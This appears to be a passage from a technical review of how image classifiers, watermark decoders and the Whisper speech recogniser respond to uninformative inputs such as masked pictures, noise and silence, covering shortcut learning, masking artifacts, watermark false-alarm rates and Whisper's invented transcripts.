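Four standard image networks were trained on pictures with a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. All four networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

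In another version, Shah and colleagues made the simple number uninformative for some examples, so that a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. A classifier using any one of the other numbers, which now had seven bands, could still reach 100%. The networks scored about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the simple number was shuffled. Predictive power cannot explain this preference for the simple number, because each of the numbers the networks ignored was more predictive.

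### When the shortcut loses

Later work supports the claim that networks learn simple features first but disputes that this advantage is permanent. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a label that depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

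The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well. The shortcut survives in a separate part of the network. This resembles the penalised digit network, which used shape on digits and colour on blanks.

Li and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on coloured digits relied mainly on colour early in training and on shape later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the reliance on colour, while computing each update from fewer examples reduced it. Their theory of this effect assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features.

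The amount of training data also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length of the description under a given rule is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label caused by the rule's errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 5,000 bits and adds 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total when there are fewer than 10,000 examples, and the intended rule does when there are more.

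In tests on coloured digits, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data, as this account predicts, but more data was not always better. Every picture also carried a watermark that identified which group of training pictures it came from. The many watermark patterns were hard to learn but highly predictive, so a network with enough data would come to rely on them too. With less data, the same bias toward simple rules kept the network from relying on them.

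Evidence from less artificial pictures is more limited. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to recognise textures often relied on a few low-frequency features, which describe gradual changes across a picture, even though fine detail predicted the label better. A picture's average brightness is its lowest-frequency component, so networks could plausibly use darkness as a shortcut of this kind.

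### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

The background of a photograph is a superficial feature that occurs naturally. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then cut out the objects and put them on other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three networks: one trained on ordinary photographs, one on four times as many, and one on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

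| Test pictures | Ordinary photographs | Four times as many | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Background only, gap filled with more background | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |
| Background only, gap filled with black | 32.9 | 34.0 | 15.3 |

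Cutting and pasting alone lowered the first network's accuracy by 12 points, as the row with backgrounds from the same class shows. Compared with that row, accuracy was 11 points lower with a black background and 20 points lower with a random one, so removing the background did less harm than replacing it with a misleading one. When the object was missing, the network could still name its class from the background far more often than by chance.

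The size of the black gap reveals the size of the object, so some of the accuracy in the last row may come from the gap. A network trained only on objects against black, and so never on informative backgrounds, still classified 23.6% of the pictures with a black gap correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also planted a false cue by training a network on pictures in which each object always had a background from the next class in the list. The network correctly classified 78.1% of new pictures made in the same way, but only 48.5% of pictures in which the objects had backgrounds from their own class. It did worse on these more natural pictures because it had learned to associate each class of object with the next class's backgrounds.

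Training on four times as many photographs reduced the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds only from 20 to 14 points, and the difference hardly changed across a separate series of increasingly large training sets. These results do not contradict Marty and colleagues, since backgrounds were still informative in the additional photographs. Training on random backgrounds removed the difference completely but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 13 points.

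These networks were trained on datasets that the researchers had assembled, whereas *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 existing models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower when objects were shown without their natural background, and replacing it with black, white or noise made little difference. If black had been a strong cue for particular classes, a black background should have lowered accuracy more than a white one. However, a visible object may outweigh such a cue, so the result does not show how the models would label an entirely black image.

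Bersch and colleagues also removed the objects and filled the gaps with artificial scenery. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, when guessing would give 0.1%. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled the labels. Other wrong answers were reasonable descriptions of the remaining background, such as "seashore" for a coast.

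### Dark corners and melanoma

Dermatologists photograph skin through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a round lens that often leaves the corners of the picture dark. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) studied how these corners affect a classifier that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. They used 6,126 pictures without dark corners for training and validation, and 4,124 pictures with dark corners for testing. Half the pictures in each set showed melanomas.

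The classifier trained on clean pictures recognised 90% of the melanomas in the test set but only 23% of the other lesions. A second classifier, trained on the same pictures with realistic, soft-edged dark corners added, recognised 49% of the other lesions. Pewton and colleagues conclude that the second classifier had learned to ignore dark corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma.

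However, the share of melanomas recognised fell from 90% to 73%. The second classifier was right about roughly 540 more harmless lesions but missed roughly 350 more melanomas. This trade-off was most extreme for the 846 pictures with the largest corners. The last column below follows from the other two because the classes are equal in size.

| Largest corners | Melanomas recognised | Other lesions recognised | All pictures labelled melanoma |
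|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Clean training, corners painted over in the test pictures | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Training with artificial corners | 39% | 80% | about 30% |

The middle row is the best evidence that the corners caused the melanoma labels. It used the same classifier and lesions as the top row, but software had filled in the corners from the surrounding skin. The clean training pictures had no dark corners, so the classifier cannot have learned that corners accompany melanoma. It more likely learned to associate dark colors with melanoma from the lesions, since the most common kind of melanoma is often dark brown or black.

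Even so, the experiment does not isolate darkness, because painting over a corner removes an unfamiliar shape as well as a dark area. The classes were balanced in training, so a fallback output would be close to 0.5, where a small change decides the label. The study reports labels and accuracies but not the classifier's confidence. White corners of the same shape would be a useful control. If they also produced "melanoma", darkness would not be the explanation. Pewton and colleagues also found faint patterns in the corners, probably light leaking from the dermoscope, that may have affected the labels.

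The claim that the second classifier learned to ignore the corners is even weaker. The classifier was right on 81% of the validation pictures, which had the same artificial corners, but on only 60% of the pictures with the largest real corners, where it missed most melanomas. Large corners hide part of the skin, which may explain some of the drop. But the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks melanomas above other lesions, rose only from 0.58 to 0.63 on these pictures. Training with artificial corners changed which label the classifier favored much more than it improved its ability to tell the two classes apart.

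The corners also don't explain all the false alarms. In the pictures where dark corners covered less than 1% of the image, the first classifier recognised 26% of the harmless lesions as harmless before software painted over the corners and 27% afterwards. Something else about the test pictures must have led it to label most of the harmless lesions as melanoma. The researchers had balanced the sets by adding 1,493 harmless lesions to the test pictures and melanomas from another collection to the clean ones, so differences between sources are a possible cause.

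### From a planted shortcut to a deployed detector

Planting a shortcut in the training data can show that a network is able to rely on such a feature, but not that a detector in use does. The result depends on how closely the feature follows the label, how many exceptions there are and how hard the alternative is, all of which the experimenter chooses. Xiao and colleagues found that random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of networks trained on their nine classes by 13 to 22 points, and that of networks trained on all of ImageNet by 6 to 14. They tested whether the larger number of classes or the larger amount of data explained the difference, and found that neither did.

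To test whether a deployed detector relies on a suspected feature, researchers have to change that feature in the detector's own inputs. Tanaka and colleagues did this for models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. They stretched the problems' numerical scale in a way that could not affect the algorithms, and the models' R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. They had to know which changes should make no difference, but they did not need a planted feature. An equivalent test for a guard model would change a prompt's format while keeping its meaning.

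## Experiments that give image models black, masked or random pictures

Many tools for explaining image classifiers replace a region of a picture with black pixels and treat the change in the output as a measure of the region's importance. This assumes that the black pixels don't affect the output themselves. In 2022, Jain and colleagues tested this assumption on a ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares.

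The photographs covered ImageNet's 1,000 classes about evenly, so an accurate classifier should output every label about equally often. When a random half of the squares were black, the ResNet's outputs skewed heavily towards "maze" and a few other unrelated classes. It labelled one picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black.

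The loss of information does not explain these errors, because the ResNet's labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first. They also measured how closely each new label was related to the original in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Once a quarter of the squares were black, the new labels mostly had nothing to do with the picture.

Half-covered pictures are more informative than fully covered ones. Fully black pictures are all the same input, so a classifier must give them the same label, and the entropy of its outputs across them is zero whatever it has learned. Half-covered photographs still differ from one another, so if a classifier gives most of them the same few labels, that needs an explanation.

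Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, a network that converts each square of a picture into a list of numbers called a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could delete a square's token instead of painting the square black. With half of the tokens deleted, the transformer's labels were still spread almost evenly over the classes, and it labeled the flatworm picture either "flatworm" or "sea slug". When the researchers painted the squares black instead, the transformer did somewhat worse, but still much better than the ResNet. Deleting tokens therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the two networks.

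They also trained a new ResNet on pictures with half the squares blacked out at random. As squares were removed from a picture, it kept its original label far more often than the ordinary ResNet did. Black squares were equally common in every class of its training pictures, so they did not help predict any label. The remedy for the owl detector's black frame works the same way.

The choice of colour can also distort explanations of a classifier. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, covers random sets of regions and uses the classifier's outputs to estimate how much each region matters. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different covering colours. The regions it ranked as most important differed from colour to colour almost as much as randomly chosen regions would.

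### Why black is not neutral

Most image networks rescale brightness by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a black pixel, though stored as 0, is not a neutral input. If the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22, a black pixel enters the network as about −2 and a pixel of average grey enters as 0. Jain and colleagues point out that even a true zero is an arbitrary choice if the network has bias terms or the mask covers only part of the picture.

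A partial mask also creates edges. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives 0 inside a black square and 2 at the border between average grey and black. Covering 98 of the 196 squares at random creates about 183 such borders, each 16 pixels long, compared with 14 if the covered squares form one half of the picture. Mazes and crosswords typically have long straight edges that meet at right angles.

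Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 had strong activations along the edges of masked regions. Averaged over all amounts of masking, its accuracy was 18% when they blacked out squares in random order and 34% when they blacked out the most important squares first. The important squares tend to lie together, so covering them creates fewer edges and avoids the maze-like pattern that scattered squares form.

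Layer masking is designed to avoid both the edges and the colour of a mask. At every layer, it discards the masked region and fills a narrow strip along the border with averages of the neighbouring values. With layer masking, the same ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of pictures correctly after half of each picture's squares were removed. The visible half therefore usually contained enough information for the right label, and most of the errors with black squares came from the squares themselves.

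### The colour and outline of the mask

Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the squares filled with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture, or a random colour for each pixel. The results were close to those for black. Blurring the squares reduced the effect but did not remove it. The pattern of the squares therefore appears to matter more than their colour in an ordinary ResNet.

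Colour matters much more in some other networks. Many training recipes grey out random patches of training pictures to make the network more robust. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black and grey squares in networks with and without such training. The table averages over all amounts of masking, with squares removed in random order. Label entropy, the entropy of the output distribution, never exceeded about 5.9 in their tests.

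| Network | Accuracy, black | Accuracy, grey | Label entropy, black | Label entropy, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 18% | 24% | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, grey patches in training | 65% | 72% | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| MobileNet-v3, grey patches in training | 27% | 62% | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| EfficientNet, grey patches in training | 25% | 66% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

In MobileNet and EfficientNet, changing the squares from grey to black cut accuracy by more than half and concentrated the predictions on fewer labels. A pure fallback cannot explain this. But these networks were trained on images with grey patches, so the difference may reflect that training rather than a link between black and any particular label. Tolerance of grey can carry over to black, as it did in the second ResNet-50.

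The most direct evidence that black can favour a particular label comes from images of birds. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered a prairie grouse with a black mask in the shape of the bird, the ResNet-50 often labelled it "black grouse", and it often labelled a covered bee eater "kite" or "vulture". Layer masking, which adds no colour, caused fewer errors in such classes. The mask's blackness acted as a cue, but not necessarily a shortcut, since black plumage is a real feature of a black grouse. The background and the bird's outline were still visible and may also have contributed. As with the dark corners on skin photographs, a comparison with white masks of the same shape would help to isolate the effect of colour.

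A mask's outline alone can reveal the object it hides. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into four pieces and moved them to the opposite corners of the picture, which kept the colour and the covered area the same but removed the object's outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines, the results indicated that the network used the shape of a black or grey mask to name the hidden object. The ResNet-50 trained with grey patches still used the mask's shape for sunglasses and megaliths, although grey squares otherwise hardly affected its accuracy.

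### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and mirror images, a simpler method than most developers now use. Their "maze" result may therefore overstate the problem in current models. The 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested in 2026 also responded similarly to black, white and noisy backgrounds. But that test left the object whole and covered mostly connected areas, so it would not have produced a maze.

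The bias persists. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls it "superficial" because a linear correction of a model's final scores is enough to reduce it. For example, if black squares add about 4 to the score for "maze" in every picture, a picture of a flatworm might score 8 for "flatworm" and 10 for "maze". Subtracting 4 from the "maze" score restores the right label. This works only if the scores still carry information about the visible part of the picture, which they would not if the model had fallen back completely on a default output. The paper adds that some kinds of model may be harder to correct, and that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with the architecture and the training data.

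Missing pixels can also become a shortcut feature. Satellite pictures often have gaps where clouds blocked the view. In *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection*, Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues (2025) studied methane leak detectors whose training pictures had a chance association between the number of missing pixels and the label. The detectors learned this association and missed plumes in pictures with large gaps. Resampling the training data and filling the gaps with estimated values each reduced the bias without lowering precision or recall.

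The methane detectors had learned a coincidental link between missing pixels and labels in their training data. The ResNet also responded to missing pixels, but it had probably learned what real mazes and crosswords look like, and the black squares happened to look similar. A default label on a masked picture may therefore come from a flaw in the training data or from a correct feature that the mask resembles.

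### White noise

In a white noise picture, every pixel is random and independent of the others. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million such pictures to small networks and averaged the pictures that received each label. Neuroscientists use the same method to study vision in people and animals.

A linear classifier illustrates what the averages can reveal. Suppose it answers "yes" when w·n + b is positive, where n is a noise picture centred on zero, w holds the weights and b is the bias term. The part of n at right angles to w does not affect the answer, so it averages out. The part along w is larger than usual in the pictures that get a "yes", so their average is a faint image of w. Changing b changes how many pictures get a "yes", but not the direction of their average. The average picture therefore depends on the network's features, while the number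 of pictures per label depends partly on its constants. For a deep network, this holds only approximately.

Borji and Lin's main network had two convolutional layers and recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy. It labelled most of the noise pictures "8". They suggest this is because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. The averages of the noise pictures labelled 0 to 7 were mostly easy to recognise as those digits. The network also gave each average the same label as the pictures in it, except for the average for 8, which it labelled "2".

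Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages held by using them to classify real test pictures. They multiplied each test picture by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the label with the largest sum. They repeated the test with structured noise, which they built from wave patterns found in real training pictures. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains small pictures of clothing. Like MNIST and CIFAR-10, it has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

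| Dataset | Classifier tested with noise | Kind of noise | Real pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | White | 25.8% |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | White | 47.6% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | Structured | 35.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | Structured | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | White | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | Structured | 21.7% |

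For comparison, the averages of the real training pictures classified 63.1% of MNIST digits and 28.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The averages from logistic regression, a linear classifier, did not look like digits, but they worked better than the recognisable ones from the convolutional network. Whether people can recognise an average is therefore a poor guide to how much information it contains.

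These accuracies are evidence against a pure fallback. If the noise did not affect the output, every noise picture would get the same label and there would be no differences between averages to exploit. Instead, a noise picture was more likely to be labeled "3" if it happened to be brighter where a 3 has its strokes.

The preference for "8" is harder to explain. In MNIST's training set, 1 is the most common digit, with about 11% of the examples, while 8 has just under 10%. The optimal constant solution would therefore label every noise picture "1". Two other kinds of network that Borji and Lin tested never gave noise that label. However, the difference in frequency corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.14, so a small effect shared by all the noise pictures, such as their unusual brightness, could outweigh it. The network's confidence on noise would help show whether the effect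 was small.

Another of their experiments shows that bias terms do matter when the signal is weak. They mixed digits with noise and raised the bias terms in the network's final layer to favour a chosen digit. The network then recognised that digit at higher levels of noise, and this held for every digit.

A network trained on Fashion-MNIST labelled 48% of a million structured noise pictures as bags, 22% as pullovers and 18% as shirts. It labelled only three pictures as sandals. The entropy of its outputs was 2.05 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32. All ten classes are equally common in the training set, so label frequencies cannot explain the preference. Bags, pullovers and shirts fill much of the frame, as noise does, while a sandal leaves most of it black, so the network may have used the filled area as a cue.

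The ImageNet results, from networks dating from 2014 to 2018, were more extreme. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave all one million pictures the same label. DenseNet-201 used two labels, VGG-19 six and MnasNet 78, whereas ResNet-152 used 436 and ResNet-101 used 461. The pictures were structured noise, not white noise, and measured only 32 pixels across, although the networks had trained on pictures of 224 pixels. The small size may explain part of the concentration on a few labels. Without knowing the networks' confidence, we can't tell whether the single label was a confident error or a slight preference in a near-even spread of probability.

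Noise can also reveal a shortcut that ordinary tests miss. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the corner of half the zeros in MNIST's training set and relabelled them as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified zeros that had a cross as ones. When they averaged its responses to white noise, a strong spot appeared where the cross had been. They got similar results when they marked eights, and when they marked birds in CIFAR-10 and relabelled them as cats.

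The cross showed up in the averages because it always occupied the same few pixels and the researchers used many noise pictures. On MNIST, digits began to appear after about 10,000 noise pictures. The most common label on noise would have been much less informative, since a model could label noise "1" most often for many reasons.

### Watermark decoders on unmarked pictures

An image watermark is a pattern, too faint for people to see, that lets software recognise pictures from a particular AI model. The software includes a decoder, a detector whose input usually contains no signal. A large platform, for example, might check a billion pictures a day, most of them unmarked. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose decoder outputs 48 bits for every picture. The software compares these bits with a secret 48-bit key and flags the picture if at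 least τ of them match.

The designers need to know how often an unmarked picture will match by chance. They assume that each bit of its output is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others, like 48 tosses of a fair coin. The false-alarm rate is then

P = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed over i from τ to 48

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. For a limit of one false alarm in a million, Fernandez and colleagues set τ to 41, for which the formula gives 0.3 in a million. A threshold of 40 would give 1.7.

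The formula can be badly wrong if the bits depend on one another. Suppose the 48 bits form 24 pairs, and the two bits in each pair are always equal, both in the decoder's output and in the key. A picture then reaches the threshold by matching at least 21 of the 24 pairs, which happens about 139 times in a million. Biased bits can cause a larger error. If each bit has an 80% chance of matching the key, about 23% of unmarked pictures reach the threshold.

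The size of the error depends on the key. A random key has an even chance of matching each bit, whatever the decoder outputs, so the formula is correct when averaged over all possible keys, even for a decoder that outputs the same 48 bits for every unmarked picture. But a key close to that default output would cause constant false alarms, and a test with a few random keys can miss this.

In *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025) showed this with a million unmarked pictures. They tested Stable Signature without its usual correction and two other decoders, TrustMark (2023) and VideoSeal (2024). They measured the angle between the key and each decoder's raw scores instead of comparing bits, a test that requires similar assumptions. All three decoders' outputs were biased, correlated or both. With ten random keys, the false-alarm rate still matched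 the formula. With a key chosen to match the decoder's average output, about one picture in 100 caused a false alarm, when the formula predicted one in a million.

Fernandez and colleagues had already found such a bias in their decoder. Before correction, one of its bits was 1 for about 95% of unmarked pictures. Random messages in training make each bit 0 as often as 1, so the best constant score is zero, as with balanced classes. The optimal constant solution therefore does not predict which value the bit will take, and a small offset common to most unmarked pictures is enough to give them the same value. The offset could come from the decoder's constants or from some property that most photographs share. Training does nothing to remove it if the decoder never receives an unmarked picture.

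Both teams corrected the outputs by whitening, a linear transformation that removes average values and correlations. Gesny and colleagues computed the average output b and the covariance matrix Σ over the million unmarked pictures. They factored Σ into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and replaced each output φ with

φ_w = L⁻¹(φ − b)

With a single output, L is the standard deviation. If that output is normally distributed on unmarked pictures, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is positive for about 93% of them. Subtracting 1.5 makes it positive for only half.

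After whitening, false-alarm rates matched the theory for the worst-case key too, on the original collection and on a million pictures from another. But a million pictures can confirm rates only down to about one in a million, and designers often claim much lower rates. Fernandez and colleagues, for instance, report results at one in a billion. They tested their whitened decoder on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and found rates close to the theory, but they used ten random keys, which is a less demanding test than using the worst-case key.

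Whitening also depends on the pictures used to compute it. Fernandez and colleagues computed theirs from photographs, then applied the decoder to unmarked pictures from an image generator. The most biased bit was still 1 for 68% of them, compared with at most 52% in a simulation with fair coins. They suggest that generated pictures differ from photographs in a way that affects the bits. If so, the decoder's default output is not a pure fallback, because it depends partly on the kind of picture.

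Designers can instead train the decoder to give a harmless default output. Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, used a decoder that assigns a probability to each of 128 watermarks. For unmarked pictures, they added the loss

−Σ (1/128) ln qₖ

where qₖ is the probability of watermark k. This loss is smallest when every watermark has a probability of 1/128. Nearly equal probabilities can still produce a fixed answer if the software always chooses the largest, so Ditria and Drummond drew a watermark at random according to the probabilities. Fernandez and colleagues had also tried extra loss terms during training, but their bits remained biased, so they used whitening instead.

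## Observations of speech recognition on silence and noise

Since Whisper can output any text, the wording of its defaults gives clues to where they came from.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. The company cut this audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with the matching part of the transcript (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Whisper also processes 30 seconds at a time when in use, and its software pads shorter clips with digital silence.

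An encoder first converts the sound into activations, h. A decoder then produces the transcript one token at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes each step as

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

where yᵢ is the next token, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens so far, and c is a short prompt that specifies, for example, the language. The decoder is therefore a language model, a program that predicts the next word, with sound as an additional input.

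Suppose "thank you" is 1,000 times as common in the training transcripts as "tank two". A clear recording of someone saying "tank two" might fit those words 100,000 times better than it fits "thank you", which makes "tank two" 100 times as likely overall. The hum of a fridge fits both equally badly, so "thank you" remains 1,000 times as likely. Training pushes Whisper's probabilities towards the same result, although Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately. Once the decoder has output "thanks for", "watching" is a likely next word whatever the sound, so even a hum can lead to a fluent sentence.

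Whisper's software discards a transcript only if the estimated probability of no speech exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, or a typical probability of about 0.37 per token. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented text often passes this check because Whisper assigns it a high probability. That high probability is weak evidence that the text is not a default output, since most words in a stock phrase are easy to predict from the ones before them.

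### A few phrases and a long tail

Barański and colleagues gave Whisper's large-v3 model 301,317 recordings without speech. Most were everyday sounds from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and 9,301 were silence or artificial noise. The researchers left out music and anything labelled as containing a human voice. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings.

The most common of these invented outputs was "thank you" (24.76%), followed by "thanks for watching" (10.32%), "so" (3.80%), "thank you for watching" (2.58%) and "the" (2.50%). The ten most common outputs account for about half of the total.

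The other half is very varied. Whisper produced 41,231 different outputs, and all but 1,270 occurred only once. These one-off texts make up a third of the inventions. The published shares imply an entropy between 8 and 9.5 bits, about the same as an even spread over several hundred phrases. The outputs are therefore much less concentrated than the share of the top output alone would suggest.

A fallback alone cannot explain this variety, and some outputs clearly reflect the sound. "Meow" was among the fifteen most common outputs, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes Whisper transcribing a dog's barking as "dog, dog, dog, dog". But the type of sound had only a modest effect on how often Whisper hallucinated text. The rate ranged from 31% to 49% across six broad categories, such as animals and natural sounds.

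The most common phrase also depends on the collection of recordings. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Whisper transcribed 55.2% of them, about 4,800 clips, as "so". That is slightly more than all the "so" outputs that Barański and colleagues counted in their much larger collection, which included UrbanSound8K. Most of their "so" outputs may therefore have come from this one dataset.

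### The same sound, cut differently

Barański and colleagues also took 200 recordings and cut or repeated each one to make clips of fixed lengths. The last two columns show the percentage of clips for which Whisper invented text.

| Clip length | Clips with invented text | Same text as for the original recording | One of the 30 most common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 25.3% | 84.2% |
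| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 30.8% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 17.8% | 84.6% |

When Whisper hallucinated text for a recut clip, the text usually differed from its output for the original recording, so the kind of sound alone does not determine the text. Clip length affected both how often Whisper hallucinated text and how often that text was one of the common phrases.

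Padding can be at most part of the cause of the invented text. A user in the online discussion *Getting quite a bit of "Thank you for watching!" during silence* blamed it because it makes a short clip look like the silent end of a video. This fits the results for the one-second clips, which reach the encoder with 29 seconds of padding. But the 30-second clips have no padding and produced invented text even more often, while the ten-second clips, which are two-thirds padding, produced the least. The 200 recordings were also unusually prone to invented text, since 70.5% of them had produced some at their original length.

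### Where the phrases come from

"Thanks for watching" is a phrase people use to end videos. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", which made up 0.46% of the invented outputs in Barański and colleagues' test, is a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects similar reports from other languages, including a German credit for subtitles by the broadcaster ZDF and a Romanian reminder to like and subscribe. *MOSEL* (2024), which describes a collection of European speech data, reports that Whisper sometimes transcribed whole segments as the single word for "thank you" in Czech or Lithuanian. In the GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models*, both an early version of Whisper and large-v3 added YouTube-style farewells to a recording that never mentioned social media.

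Healy's explanation is that subtitlers often put their credits at the end of a video, so Whisper learned to associate silence with the end of a recording. This inference rests mainly on the wording of the phrases. Radford and colleagues say only that the audio and transcripts came from the internet, and OpenAI has not released them, so outsiders cannot count how often a credit accompanied silence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites a press report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos, but this is not direct evidence of what Whisper itself was trained on.

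Whisper's development provides better evidence. Early versions tended to insert speakers' names, which were plausible but almost always wrong. Many training transcripts included these names, although they can rarely be inferred from 30 seconds of audio. When Radford and colleagues briefly trained the models further on transcripts without speaker names, the models stopped inserting them. Training on text that has no counterpart in the audio, such as subtitle credits, can therefore lead a model to invent similar text.

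Even if the phrases come from subtitles, they could have become defaults in two ways. They may be common across the training transcripts, so that the decoder falls back on something like the optimal constant solution, or they may have accompanied silence in particular. Suppose 40 of 1,000 training segments are silent. "So" opens 50 transcripts, all of them of speech, while "Thank" opens 30, of which 25 belong to silent segments. A decoder that ignored the sound would start with "So" because it opens more transcripts than "Thank", but a decoder that had learned what accompanies silence would start with "Thank" on silence, since it opens 25 of the 40 transcripts for silent segments.

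Whisper's outputs seem to include both kinds. "So", "the" and "you" are frequent words that a decoder could produce without any information from the sound. The credits are harder to explain by frequency, because presumably few transcripts begin with "Subtitles by". Silence, or something like it, must make that opening much more likely than usual. "Thank you" could belong to either kind, since people say it often in general and also at the end of videos.

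OpenAI trained Whisper on segments without speech, labeled with a special "no speech" token, but used only a sample of them. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that Whisper invents text because it lacked such examples, and reports adding 100 hours of non-speech audio to the training data for its own models. Aparin and colleagues instead blame silent segments that were paired with arbitrary text. Both explanations may be right, since either problem would make Whisper less likely to respond to silence with an empty transcript.

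Other recognisers are less prone to the problem. Wang and colleagues tested a model with a different design, CTC, which assigns a letter, word piece or "blank" to each short slice of audio and does not feed its earlier output back in. It produced text for 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. The two models were also trained on different data, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

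### Invented passages in real conversations

Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings that do contain speech. They used 13,140 segments, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a comparison group. In the main count, 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences.

The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful. About 19% of all transcripts with invented text involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a video presenter or gave a web address. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

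These figures probably undercount default outputs. To find invented text, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and examined segments whose transcripts differed. If Whisper had added the same "thank you" both times, they would have missed it. The study therefore mostly covers unusual inventions, which may also be the more harmful ones.

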